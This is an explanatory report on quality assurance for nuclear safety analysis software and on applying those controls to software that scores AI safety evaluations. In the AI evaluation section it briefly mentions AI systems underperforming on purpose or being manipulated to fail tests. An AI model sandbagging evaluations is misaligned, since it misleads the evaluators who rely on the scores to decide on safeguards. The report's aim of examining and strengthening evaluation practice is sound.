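# Software quality assurance for codes used in safety decisions, and its application to software that scores AI safety evaluations

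## How computer codes enter safety decisions

Software quality assurance is the set of controls (tests, records, training, reviews) that gives people grounds for relying on a program. It matters most where a real-world test is not possible. For example, no operator will break the largest pipe in a working reactor to see whether the fuel survives. Engineers instead use a simulation code, a program that calculates how a physical system would behave, and a regulator grants or refuses a licence partly on the result. A mistake in the program, its data or its use can therefore affect the licensing decision without anyone noticing.

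### From a broken pipe to a licence

Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors is one example. Most power reactors use ordinary water to cool their fuel pellets, which sit in thin metal tubes called cladding and keep giving off heat even after the reactor is shut down. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the cladding heats up, reacts with steam and may turn brittle or burst. An emergency core cooling system has to get water back in before that happens. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has regulated since 1974 how an applicant must show that its system would do this. The current text of the regulation is in *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, on the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations.

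The applicant first postulates accidents. A loss-of-coolant accident, as the regulation defines it, is a hypothetical pipe break that drains water faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. The largest break the regulation covers is a complete rupture of the biggest pipe in the cooling circuit, with water pouring from both ends. The applicant has to calculate enough breaks of different sizes and locations to be confident that the worst one is among them. For each break, a user prepares an input deck, which is the full set of data and options for one calculation, such as the pipe dimensions, the power in each part of the core, when the pumps start, and where the break is. The code then steps through the accident and computes, among other things, how hot the cladding gets.

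The temperature of the fuel cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, and the reaction of the metal with water or steam must not release more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool, and it must stay cool for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

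The applicant must compare the method with experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability that the result stays within the criteria. Suppose, with invented figures, that the method calculates a temperature of 1,950 °F for the worst break and the engineers estimate the uncertainty at plus or minus 150 °F. The upper end of the range is then 2,100 °F, which meets this criterion by 100 °F. The NRC also accepts an older approach, in which the applicant builds the calculation from features that the agency prescribes in Appendix K.

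The NRC's requirements here cover the whole "evaluation model", which eCFR defines as one or more computer programs together with everything else needed to apply them to a particular accident. This includes the mathematical models, the assumptions, the parameter values, the procedure for handling input and output, and any analysis done outside the computer. Under this definition, two engineers who run the same code with different assumptions are using different evaluation models. If the NRC finds that a plant's evaluation does not meet the regulation, it may restrict how the reactor operates.

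The duty continues after the licence is granted. An applicant or operator that finds an error in the model, or in how someone applied it, must estimate the effect on the calculated peak temperature and report it, at least once a year for small errors and within 30 days for significant ones. Errors are significant if the absolute sizes of their effects add up to more than 50 °F. If the invented plant finds one error that had made the answer 30 °F too low and another that had made it 25 °F too high, the net change is 5 °F but the total is 55 °F, so the operator has 30 days to report and to propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. This seems right, because errors that happen to cancel are still errors, and the next pair may not cancel. If a correction pushes the result over a limit, the operator must propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

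For accidents that release radioactivity, the code computes a dose to people near the plant. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives the limit as 25 rem (a unit of radiation dose) for design-basis accidents, which the plant must be designed to withstand. The limit applies under Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors that the NRC made final in 2026.

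Software quality assurance cannot correct a badly chosen limit, so a decision based on a doubtful limit is doubtful even if the code is perfect. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed revising the cladding criteria because research had identified new ways in which zirconium cladding turns brittle during a loss of coolant. The 2,200 °F and 17% limits were still in the regulation in July 2026.

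### Verification, validation and qualification

Verification checks that a program correctly implements its specification or equations. For the cooling calculation, that means showing that the code solves its equations for heat and flow accurately and contains no errors such as a wrong sign or unit. Validation checks that a program's results match reality closely enough for the intended use, here by comparing computed temperatures with those measured in experiments on heated fuel rods.

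*Quality Assurance* (2011), a Department of Energy order for the nuclear sites the department owns, takes its definitions from IEEE 1012-2004, a general software engineering standard. The standard describes verification as "building the software correctly" and validated software as software that "solves the right problem". It also allows validation to mean a check against specified requirements, which blurs the distinction between the two. Verification cannot supply the comparison with measurements that a simulation code needs.

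A code can easily pass one check and fail the other. Overheated cladding swells under the pressure inside it and may burst, which lets steam react with the inner surface too. Appendix K, also in the eCFR, therefore requires applicants to predict swelling and rupture, and to count the reaction on the inner surface for at least 1.5 inches on each side of the rupture. A code without that physics could solve all its equations accurately and still calculate too little oxidation. The opposite failure is harder to detect. If a developer has adjusted a coefficient until the output fits the experiments, the adjustment may hide a coding error, and the code will look valid until someone uses it under conditions far from those experiments.

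Qualification is the documented finding that a program, or a person using it, is fit for a stated safety use. The finding covers only that use. Good evidence on large pipe breaks does not qualify a code for small ones, where the water drains slowly and different physics determines the outcome. A qualified code is also of little use to an unqualified user, because with one wrong pipe diameter in the input deck, the code calculates a precise temperature for a plant that differs from the real one.

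### Software that acts and software that informs

Reactors also contain software that detects falling pressure and starts the pumps. In its 2011 order, the Department of Energy distinguished this software from analysis software. "Safety system software" performs a safety function as part of the plant's equipment. Engineers use "safety and hazard analysis software and design software", which is not part of the equipment, to classify, design or analyse the facility. A further category covers programs that support safety management, such as administrative controls on hazards. The cooling calculation is analysis software, since people use it only to make decisions and it does not control any equipment.

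Analysis software is not necessarily safer than control software, because its errors can be harder to detect. A test or ordinary operation may expose a failure in a control program. An error in an accident analysis does not change how the plant runs, but it can leave the plant with less safety margin than its owners believe, and the accident that would reveal the error may never happen. *Non-Real-Time, High-Integrity Software for the Nuclear Industry* (2013), the American Nuclear Society's voluntary standard for developers of such codes, is mainly concerned with undetected errors. It warns that some calculations are so complex that ordinary peer review is unlikely to find the mistakes, and that hand calculations or comparisons with another code may not be enough either.

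The rules for analysis codes partly descend from rules for control software. In *Software Quality Assurance*, Wallace, Peng and Ippolito (1992) reviewed an early nuclear software standard for the NRC, with power plant safety systems in mind. They found that only one of its sections dealt with anything specific to nuclear facilities. The American Nuclear Society took much of its 2013 standard from NRC-sponsored guidelines for real-time software, but had to add requirements for developing and validating physical models.

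### The regimes and their legal force

Who must follow which of these practices depends on who owns the plant and on what that owner has signed.

| Field | Main text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US commercial reactors | 10 CFR 50, Appendix B | Federal regulation, binding on licence applicants and holders |
| Department of Energy nuclear facilities | 10 CFR 830 | Federal regulation, binding on the contractors who run them |
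| The same facilities | Order 414.1 | Binding on department staff directly and on contractors through their contracts |
| Nuclear industry generally | NQA-1, a standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) | Voluntary until a regulator, an order or a contract adopts it |
| Spaceflight | NASA-STD-7009, on models and simulations | Agency standard, binding on programmes to which NASA applies it |
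| Cars | ISO 26262, on functional safety, including confidence in software tools | Voluntary international standard |
| Medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration's quality regulation, and its guidance on the credibility of simulations | The regulation binds manufacturers; the guidance does not |

The requirements in the nuclear rows may change. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a large package of changes, including a quality assurance framework that operators could use instead of Appendix B. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the alternative would set performance-based criteria and guide operators in using a graded approach, with stricter controls where an error would have greater consequences. It would also end NRC oversight of suppliers in some cases. Another proposal would affect codes directly by letting operators change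 calculation methods without the NRC review now required, provided they had adopted an acceptable programme for verification, validation and uncertainty. Safety decisions would then depend more on the operator's own checks and less on the regulator's.

Department of Energy sites fall outside the NRC's system. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025), a federal body that advises the department on its weapons-related sites, Subpart B of 10 CFR 830 requires contractors to identify hazards and set controls, and Subpart A requires them to apply quality assurance so that the controls will work when needed. Order 414.1 adds detail and binds a contractor through a clause in its contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, for instance, lists the newest version of the order with the date 18 August 2026. When the department cancels an order, the old text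 stays in force in every contract that has not been amended, so two laboratories may be working to different versions at the same time. The department's guides are not binding. The cover of the Department of Energy's *Safety Software Guide* (2005) describes its contents as suggested and nonmandatory.

The force of a voluntary standard such as NQA-1 depends largely on the document that adopts it. The 2011 order made NQA-1 mandatory for safety software (the Department of Energy's term for software whose failure or error could affect nuclear safety) at new high-hazard facilities, unless the contractor could show that another standard was equivalent. The department's *Quality Assurance* (2024) reduced it to the "preferred" standard and dropped the separate requirements for safety software. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board objected to both changes and pointed out that sites had already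 been misclassifying such software. The department's *Quality Assurance* (2026), approved on 5 August, restored a short section on safety software, but it calls for "appropriate" consensus standards and does not name NQA-1.

These differences will now matter more to commercial reactors. A final rule lets applicants for an NRC licence reuse analyses and test data from reactor demonstrations by the Departments of Energy and Defense, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. A calculation done under one regime can thus support a decision under another, although the NRC says it will still review each application independently. The NRC also called the rule the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order behind the July package.

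### An AI safety evaluation, followed the same way

Developers of AI systems, and some governments, also use software to assess dangers they would rather not test in the real world. For example, they may worry that a new model could help an unskilled person break into a power grid's computers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains how testers turn such a worry into a number. The institute, a British government body that tests models before and after release, published it before February 2025, so the details describe its early practice.

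The testers start with a pathway to harm and write tasks that represent steps along it. In cybersecurity, the institute extensively used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. The harness is the part of the evaluation software that sets up each task, calls the model and keeps the logs. The institute built an open-source framework, Inspect, for this. "Scaffolding" surrounds the model with tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. The choice of scaffolding can change how much the model accomplishes, much as the options in an input deck can change a code's results.

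The scorer then turns one recorded answer or action into a mark. For a hidden flag it can be very simple, since it only has to check whether the model produced the right text. Open-ended questions are harder to score. For these, the AI Security Institute used an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) that marks answers against written instructions. Subject experts wrote the instructions, and the institute calibrated the judge against marks from human experts. This calibration is a sort of validation, in which the experts' marks take the place of thermometer readings.

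The software then combines the marks into a score, and someone compares the score with a threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has promised to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that solves at least half of 40 tasks. The model solves 22 (55%), so the developer should add the safeguards. If the scorer wrongly rejects three of those solutions, perhaps because of a stray bracket, the score drops to 19 (47.5%) and the developer releases the model without the safeguards. Real scorers have had faults of this kind.

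At the time of writing, the institute had not yet set fixed thresholds. It hoped eventually to attach a set of evaluations to each dangerous capability and to specify in advance which results would cross a threshold. It also thought the science too young to certify any system as safe, and advised against strong claims based on automated tests alone. But it already planned to run quick automated tests first and to do slower work with human experts only when the results were worrying or surprising. A score that came out too low could therefore mean that nobody investigated further, and the institute listed such false negatives as an open problem.

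In both reactor safety analysis and AI safety evaluation, people imagine a harm, set up a case, use a program to reduce it to a number, and decide by comparing that number with a limit. An experimenter can heat a fuel rod until it bursts, but directly testing an AI system's ability to cause mass harm would itself be dangerous, so testers use substitutes and have to argue that they are good ones. A fuel rod also cannot underperform on purpose, whereas the AI Security Institute has already listed the possibility that someone might manipulate an AI system to fail particular tests. Which, if any, of the controls that engineers developed for reactor codes still work when the program's output is a score for a model's behaviour?

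## Deciding which software is covered and how strictly

The controls on a simulation code take effect only after someone decides that the code needs them. A nuclear site also runs payroll systems, stock lists and many spreadsheets, and its engineers cannot test all of these as thoroughly as a code that calculates cladding temperatures. They have to decide whether a program can affect safety and, if it can, how much harm an error would do. The US Department of Energy (DOE) has written rules for both decisions and has changed them twice in the past two years.

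### What counts as safety software

DOE replaced the 2011 order, 414.1D, with 414.1E on 18 December 2024, and replaced that with 414.1F on 5 August 2026. It keeps 414.1D as an archive copy. The latest version was part of a general overhaul of DOE directives. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in the laboratory's own contract, and the laboratory expected to spend the following weeks and months updating its policies, procedures and training to match.

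The versions differ on what they cover. The Department of Energy's 2011 order had a different test for each of its three kinds of safety software:

- Safety system software counted only if an approved safety or hazard analysis cited it.
- Safety and hazard analysis software and design software counted because of what people used it for, even if no document mentioned it.
- Safety management and administrative controls software counted if it helped to control a hazard, for example by tracking how much radioactive material is in a room so that the total stays below a limit.

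When the Department of Energy dropped the separate category in 2024, it applied graded quality assurance to all software. Each site had to define which kinds of program it would track more closely, including anything related to nuclear safety. The section that the department restored in 2026 redefines safety software as, at a minimum, software cited in a safety analysis or an approved hazard analysis. The responsible organisation decides what else to include. An inspector can apply this test quickly by searching the document, but the minimum excludes any program that engineers used for the analysis and did not mention.

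These changes can move an unchanged program in and out of the rules. For example, a site might use a spreadsheet only for emergency planning, to estimate how far a radioactive cloud would spread. A footnote in the 2011 order excluded such software. The 2024 order listed software that sets limits for emergency management as an example of what a site must track. Under the 2026 order, the spreadsheet is covered only if a safety analysis cites it or the site chooses to include it.

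### Levels A, B and C

The 2026 order contains no grading levels. Each site must decide how to grade its safety software, document the basis and get DOE's approval. The factors it considers include the size of the hazard, the software's importance to safety and the facility's life-cycle stage. A site may not use grading to eliminate a requirement.

DOE's Guide 414.1-4, *Safety Software Guide for Use with 10 CFR 830 Subpart A* (2005), provides a ready-made set of levels. The department wrote it to accompany Order 414.1C, three versions before the current order, 414.1F. Order 414.1E referred to the guide, but 414.1F does not, though the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) still listed it among relevant DOE documents in February. A site can presumably still propose these levels to the department as one reasonable way of grading.

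A program belongs to the highest level for which it meets at least one criterion. The guide then recommends how fully the site should carry out each of ten work activities, from planning to training. The table gives the recommendations for custom-developed software.

| Level | What a failure could do | Activities to carry out in full |
|---|---|---|
| A | Compromise a condition that the plant must meet to operate, reduce the margin of a safety system, or make a safety analysis or a classification err on the unsafe side | All ten: those for Level B, plus risk management, analysis of software hazards, verification and validation, and training |
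| B | Give wrong figures for people's exposure to hazards, weaken the plant's backup layers of protection, or corrupt a database that staff use for decisions about safety equipment | Those for Level C, plus project planning and configuration control |
| C | Break the terms of a permit, disturb monitoring or alarms, or affect the safe operation of other equipment | Purchasing, requirements, design and problem reporting |

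The other activities still apply at Levels B and C, but a site can scale them down. For verification and validation, a Level A program needs a review of everything its developers deliver, and each requirement must be traceable to the design and to a test. At Level B, reviewers can check only the requirements, the test plans and procedures, and the test results. A Level A program also needs continual monitoring while in use, based on its past failures and on repeated hazard assessments.

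The level also depends on the facility. DOE recommends the higher levels for facilities in its hazard categories 1 to 3 and the lower ones for facilities below category 3. Analysis software is an exception and can belong to any level at any facility, because engineers use it to determine the facility's category. Without this exception, an error in the software could put a dangerous facility in a low-hazard category, which would then justify weak controls on that same software.

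The guide is less strict about spreadsheets with formulas written by their users, which it calls "utility calculations". Even at Level A, they have to meet only four of the ten activities in full (risk management, purchasing, requirements and training). The summary recommendations for Levels B and C are identical, so a site has no reason to argue over which of the two applies. If the spreadsheet is simple, a colleague can check its result like a hand calculation. If it is too complex for that, or people reuse it often, the file with its formulas and macros should go through the whole software life cycle. This makes sense to me for calculations that someone runs once, but it relies on the owner noticing when a spreadsheet is being reused often.

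### Three other schemes

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices grade software as well, although they look at different things.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers the tools that engineers use to develop a vehicle's electronics. The engineers first rate the tool impact (TI). As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains, they may choose TI1 if they can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce a safety-related error nor fail to detect one, and must choose TI2 otherwise. They then rate their confidence that they would prevent or detect wrong output from the tool. High confidence gives a tool error detection (TD) rating of TD1, medium confidence gives TD2, and anything else gives TD3. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

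| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For the other two levels, engineers can rely on experience from earlier use, assess how the supplier developed the tool, validate the tool, or use one that its supplier developed to a safety standard. The severity of a possible accident affects which of these methods the standard recommends most strongly, but not the confidence level. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), engineers validated an existing verification tool on a subset of all possible test cases. They considered this sufficient because they wanted to show that the tool was accurate, not to cover every case.

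In aviation, DO-178C governs airborne software and DO-330 governs the tools that help produce it. Airborne software has a level from A to E according to the effect of a malfunction (catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or none, as listed in *DesCert*, 2022). A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. *Bit-Precise Conformance Testing of Simulink Model Checkers* (2026) similarly describes DO-330 as recommending certification where the correctness of the output alone is unclear. The tool qualification level (TQL, with TQL-1 the strictest) depends on the software's level and on how the tool could affect that software.

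| Level of the flying software | The tool's output becomes part of that software | The tool automates a check, and engineers use the result to drop other work | The tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catastrophic) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B (hazardous) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C (major) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D (minor) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The last column is so lenient because a test program can only miss existing errors, which other checks may still find, whereas a program that generates flight code can introduce new errors into the aircraft.

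For medical devices, the ASME standard V&V 40 deals with simulations that supply evidence for a decision, such as whether an implant will crack. The Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational models uses the same approach for device submissions. The team first states the question it has to answer and the exact role of the model in answering it. It then assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence (how much the decision rests on it compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. The standard leaves the scale to the team. A simple one, with 5 as the highest risk, could look like this:

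| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low influence | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium influence | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High influence | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The result determines how much evidence the team should aim for. If the risk is higher, for instance, the team would compare the model with more experiments and require closer agreement.

### One spreadsheet under all four schemes

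A laboratory wants to know what dose a person at its fence would receive if a fire released radioactive dust. An engineer writes a spreadsheet that calculates

dose = activity released × dispersion factor × breathing rate × dose coefficient.

The dispersion factor relates the concentration in the air at the fence to the release rate, and the dose coefficient converts inhaled activity into a dose. With made-up but plausible values of 10¹¹ becquerels, 10⁻⁴ seconds per cubic metre, 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ cubic metres per second and 5 × 10⁻⁵ sieverts per becquerel, the dose is 0.165 sieverts, or 16.5 rem. The laboratory has decided to treat its ventilation filters as safety equipment only if the dose exceeds 25 rem, so it leaves them as ordinary equipment. But one formula refers to the wrong cell and uses half the correct dispersion factor, so the dose should have been 33 rem, which is above the threshold.

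In the first version of the example, this spreadsheet is the only evidence. In the second version, the laboratory has also released a harmless tracer gas, measured its concentration at the fence, and had another team calculate the dose from those measurements without using the spreadsheet. That team gets about 33 rem, and investigating the disagreement reveals the cell with the error. Only DOE's scheme is meant for this kind of calculation, so the other three schemes apply by analogy.

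| Scheme | Spreadsheet alone | With the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's guide | Level A | Level A, perhaps with less work |
| ISO 26262-8 | TCL3 | TCL2, or TCL1 if confidence is high |
| DO-330 | TQL-1 | None if someone verifies every output, otherwise TQL-1 |
| V&V 40, on the scale above | 5 | 4 or 3 |

Under DOE's guide, the spreadsheet is Level A because its failure could make a safety analysis err on the unsafe side. The criteria do not include other evidence, so the measurement does not change the level. The laboratory could still argue for less work because DOE includes "any other relevant factors" in its definition of grading and recommends judging a software failure by its contribution to the failure of the whole system.

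In the ISO scheme the spreadsheet has impact TI2. Without the measurement, the error would probably go undetected, which gives TD3 and therefore TCL3. The measurement improves detection, but how much is a matter of judgement. A tracer test on one windy afternoon would not reveal a formula that goes wrong in calm weather, so TD2 seems fair. If the laboratory claims TD1 instead, the spreadsheet does not need to be qualified.

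The DO-330 result depends on how the example is translated into the standard's terms. TQL-1 assumes that the dose goes straight into the design and that the worst outcome counts as catastrophic. The spreadsheet would be at TQL-5 if it only double-checked a design that engineers had settled by other means, and at TQL-4 if the laboratory also used the result to skip another check. The measurement removes the need for qualification only for outputs that someone actually compares with it.

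Under V&V 40, the measurement reduces the influence, but the consequence stays high. The risk falls from 5 to 4 if the laboratory gives the two sources equal weight, or to 3 if it relies mainly on the measurement.

All four schemes grade a particular use of software rather than the program itself, and they put the spreadsheet at or near their strictest grade when it is relied on alone. They also leave much of the responsibility with the user. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that under the car and aviation standards, a tool is qualified for only one application and the user is fully responsible for the qualification, although a supplier can help by providing a kit of requirements, test reports and similar documents.

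The four schemes differ mainly in how much credit they give a second source of evidence. It leaves the level unchanged under DOE's guide, reduces the risk under V&V 40, and can remove the need for qualification under the other two. V&V 40 seems to handle this best. The tracer gas shows how air moves from the building to the fence, but not how much dust a fire would release, and both teams used the same figure for that, 10¹¹ becquerels. If it is ten times too low, their answers will agree and both will be wrong. When a scheme removes the requirement entirely because a check exists, it is easy to forget what the check did not cover. DOE's guide avoids this problem, but it gives a site less reason to measure anything.

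### How grading fails

The people who grade a program often have to do the extra work that a higher grade requires, so they have a reason to grade it low. DOE lets the organisation that applies the software decide whether it is safety software. Under ISO 26262, the temptation is to overrate how reliably a tool's errors will be detected. Most tools have impact TI2, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, so claiming high confidence in detection is usually the only way to avoid qualification. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* says that TCL2 and TCL3 tools are acceptable as long as someone qualifies them, and that it is a common misconception that the aim is to get every tool into TCL1.

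Outside approval is the obvious remedy, and DOE's orders require it for the basis of grading. But the 2026 order treats a contractor's whole quality programme as approved if the department does not respond within 30 days, down from 90 in the two earlier orders. The contractor submits its general grading basis as part of the programme's description, so a weak one could take effect even if nobody in the department has examined it. This matters more now that sites have greater freedom. *DOE O 414.1E Revision* (McKeown, 2024), a briefing by a department official, lists a renewed emphasis on the graded approach among that year's major changes.

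A program that nobody has listed is not graded. Spreadsheets and short scripts are the most likely to be missed, because people write them in an afternoon and do not think of them as software. The Department of Energy (DOE) warned in 2005 that spreadsheet programs were on virtually every desktop, that users could easily change the formulas, and that macros had made them nearly as capable as conventional programming tools. The remedy is an inventory, and in 2011 DOE required each entry to give the program's name, version, description, kind, grade, specific application and responsible person. As of 2026, DOE still requires an inventory but no longer lists the fields, and the minimum definition of safety software covers only software that an analysis cites. If a safety analysis names a large dispersion code but not the spreadsheet that turns the code's output into a dose, an error in the spreadsheet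 would be in an unlisted file, outside the controls on the code.

A program's use can also grow after someone has graded it. The dose spreadsheet might start as a rough aid for planning experiments, with a low grade or none. A colleague copies it for another building, and two years later it helps to decide which safety equipment that building needs. No one has changed a formula, so no change procedure starts, but the program now belongs in Level A. The guide recommends that a site consider treating a frequently used spreadsheet as custom-developed software, but it gives no threshold for the number of uses or users. The 2026 order requires control throughout the software's life but does not list a new use as a reason to grade it again.

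The department at least partly solves this problem for widely used programs by keeping a registry of "toolbox" codes, which in 2005 held six programs for problems such as fires and the spread of radioactive material. A qualified analyst who uses one with valid inputs does not have to defend the code's qualification again. A laboratory could replace its dose spreadsheet with one of these codes. For all other software, the "specific application" field in the 2011 inventory was probably the most useful safeguard, because anyone who found the spreadsheet being used for a different purpose could see that its grade no longer applied.

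## Documentation, version control and software from outside

An inspector can learn from an inventory entry that a program exists and what people use it for. To judge whether to trust it, the inspector also needs to know what its developers meant it to do, who tested it, what they found, and how it has changed since.

### The ten work activities

In 2005, DOE divided this work into ten activities, which Order 414.1C required for safety software at the department's nuclear facilities. The table shows the main product of each.

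| Activity | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Project management and quality planning | A plan with tasks, durations, resources and dependencies |
| Risk management | A ranked list of things that could derail the project, and what to do about each |
| Configuration management | An identified version of everything, and a record of each change |
| Procurement and supplier management | Purchase documents that state technical and quality requirements |
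| Requirements identification and management | A list of what the program must do |
| Design and implementation | A design description and the code itself |
| Software safety | An analysis of how the software could fail and what would follow |
| Verification and validation | Reviews, test plans and test results |
| Problem reporting and corrective action | A log of errors, their effects and their fixes |
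| Training | Records that developers, users and evaluators know their work |

Risk management deals with risks to the software project. In its guide to the order, the Department of Energy lists examples such as requirements that keep changing, a programming language the team barely knows, and too little time for testing. Software safety is a separate activity that deals with what happens in the plant if the finished program goes wrong.

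Under the guide, the required activities also depend on where the software came from. A site that writes its own program must carry out all ten. A site that buys a finished program for a use at the strictest grade can skip the design activity, since it had no part in the design, but must still verify and validate the program in full. When an outside firm uses software to deliver a design or an analysis, only four activities remain: configuration management, procurement, requirements and problem reporting. The firm does the rest, and the department controls that work through the contract.

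The two latest orders do not list the ten activities, but the Department of Energy still requires sites to document and control safety software throughout its life. A site can still organise its work around the ten activities, and many procedures written under the older orders presumably follow them.

### From requirement to error log

Subpart 2.7 of NQA-1 covers software from acquisition or development to retirement. DOE's *Software Quality Assurance Plan and Criteria for the Safety Analysis Toolbox Codes* (2003) used it as the main basis for reviewing existing codes, and asked each developer for signed documents: a quality plan, a configuration document, requirements, a design, a test plan, a test report, user instructions and an error log.

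Suppose a program calculates the concentration of radioactive dust at a site's fence. The calculated concentration is inversely proportional to the wind speed, so doubling the wind speed halves it. Some weather stations report wind speed in metres per second and others in miles per hour. The developers want the program to handle both, and they label this requirement R-14.

| Document | What it is for | Entry for R-14 |
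|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the program must do, and how accurately | Accept wind speed in m/s or mph; the same wind must give the same concentration to within 0.1% |
| Design | How the program will do it | The input routine multiplies mph by 0.44704 and passes on m/s |
| Test plan | Test cases, with the acceptable results fixed in advance | T-31: run one release at 2 m/s and again at 4.474 mph; the answers must agree to within 0.1% |
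| Test report | What happened, on which version, and who ran the test | T-31 on version 3.1: difference 0.003%, passed |
| User instructions | How to run the program, and its limits | Enter a number and a unit; without a unit, the program assumes m/s |
| Error log | Known faults, affected versions and fixes | E-7: version 3.2 does not convert mph when it reads the wind speed from a file |

A reviewer can follow this trail in either direction. Every requirement should lead forward to a test, so if R-14 had none, the reviewer would notice the gap without running the program or reading any code. Every part of the design should lead back to a requirement. A part that does not is a function that nobody asked for and that may not have been tested.

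The reviewer can also compare the documents with each other. The test report is for version 3.1, but the site uses version 3.2, so either someone left a report out of the file or nobody repeated the test. In the example nobody repeated it, which is how E-7 reached the users. Version 3.2 treats 4.474 mph from a file as 4.474 m/s and calculates about 45% of the correct concentration. The reviewer could just as easily see a conflict between the user instructions and the design, for instance if the instructions gave miles per hour as the default.

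Some errors do not show up as gaps in the documentation. The formula divides by the wind speed, so it gives absurdly high concentrations when the air is almost still. If no one considered calm weather when writing the requirements, no requirement will cover it and the reviewer will not see that a test is missing. A wrong conversion factor would also go unnoticed if the same person copied it into both the design and the expected test result.

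NQA-1 leaves much of the detail to the site. In 2003 the Department of Energy (DOE) found that the standard's criteria were not prescriptive enough to evaluate a code, and wrote its own procedure to go with them. In 2005 DOE praised the standard's general guidance on process but noted that it lacks detailed guidance for safety software. Two sites can therefore both follow NQA-1 and keep quite different records.

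They may also be following different editions. The department's 2003 plan and 2005 guide used the 2000 edition. A 2024 DOE briefing shows that Orders 414.1D and 414.1E both named the 2008 edition with its 2009 addenda, or a later version. ASME has published several more editions since then, including one in 2024. The 2026 order names no edition, so an inspector has to check the site's own quality programme to find which one applies.

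### Keeping track of versions

The trail in the example broke between versions 3.1 and 3.2. Configuration control is meant to prevent this by identifying every version of the code, data and settings and allowing changes only through a recorded procedure.

It starts with a baseline, an approved set of code, documents, test cases and settings that belong together under one version number. Anyone who wants to change something in the baseline files a change request. For E-7, the procedure could go like this:

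1. A user reports the fault, and a developer files a request that describes it and proposes a fix.
2. The people responsible for the baseline decide whether to accept the request and which documents it affects.
3. The developer changes a copy of the code and updates the design, the test plan and, if necessary, the user instructions.
4. Testers run T-31 again, add a test that reads miles per hour from a file, and repeat the older tests.
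5. The responsible people approve the results as version 3.3 and keep version 3.2 in the archive.

Older tests are worth rerunning after a change, even if they seem unrelated to it, because a repair to one part of the code can break another. For example, the routine that reads the wind speed may also read the rainfall from the same file, so a repair to one can break the other. *Plant Engineering* (2013), a guideline by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) on accepting commercial software for nuclear safety work, suggests that changes should go through acceptance testing comparable to what the original code received.

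A program can also start giving different answers without any change to its code, for example after an operating system update. EPRI accepts running a safety-related analysis program on an ordinary workstation and operating system, but only with suitable controls. These typically include controlling the workstation's configuration and security, testing the program after any change to its computing environment, and repeating the tests at regular intervals.

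Every calculation also needs a record of the code version and input deck that produced it. Suppose the site with the faulty program has 400 dose calculations on file. If each one lists the version and input deck, the engineers can quickly find that 60 of them used version 3.2 and that nine of those read miles per hour from a file, and then redo only those nine. If the reports give only the program's name, the engineers have to investigate all 400. With the archived copy of version 3.2, they can also reproduce an old answer before correcting it and so confirm that E-7 explains the whole difference.

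### Who has to hear about an error

The site can only do this if it learns about the error. With bought software, it relies on the supplier to report errors, so EPRI recommends checking how the supplier handles problems before choosing a product. The supplier should have a documented way to receive reports, keep track of its customers and decide when to notify them. EPRI also looks for an appropriate number of notifications over time. A supplier that has never sent one may have excellent software or may not be looking for faults.

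In the commercial nuclear industry, federal law also requires companies to report defects. 10 CFR Part 21 covers defects in "basic components", roughly the parts and services on which a plant's safety functions depend. EPRI's examples of safety-related services and software include computer codes for reactor analysis. A company that discovers a deviation in a basic component normally has 60 days to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it could, the company must inform a director or responsible officer within five working days. That person must notify the NRC within two days and follow up in writing within 30 days.

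A software supplier often cannot do this evaluation. The firm that sold the dust program knows that version 3.2 can calculate less than half the correct concentration, but it does not know which customers read miles per hour from files or what they decided based on the results. Part 21 requires a supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation to inform its customers within five working days of realising that it cannot, so that they can evaluate the deviation themselves, for which they need good version records.

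The NRC drew attention to this duty in 1985 with Information Notice 85-52, on errors in dose assessment codes and reporting under Part 21. Information notices alert the industry to a problem but do not create new requirements. EPRI cites a 1986 notice, 86-77, on the handling of error reports for computer programs, in support of treating a program as a basic component.

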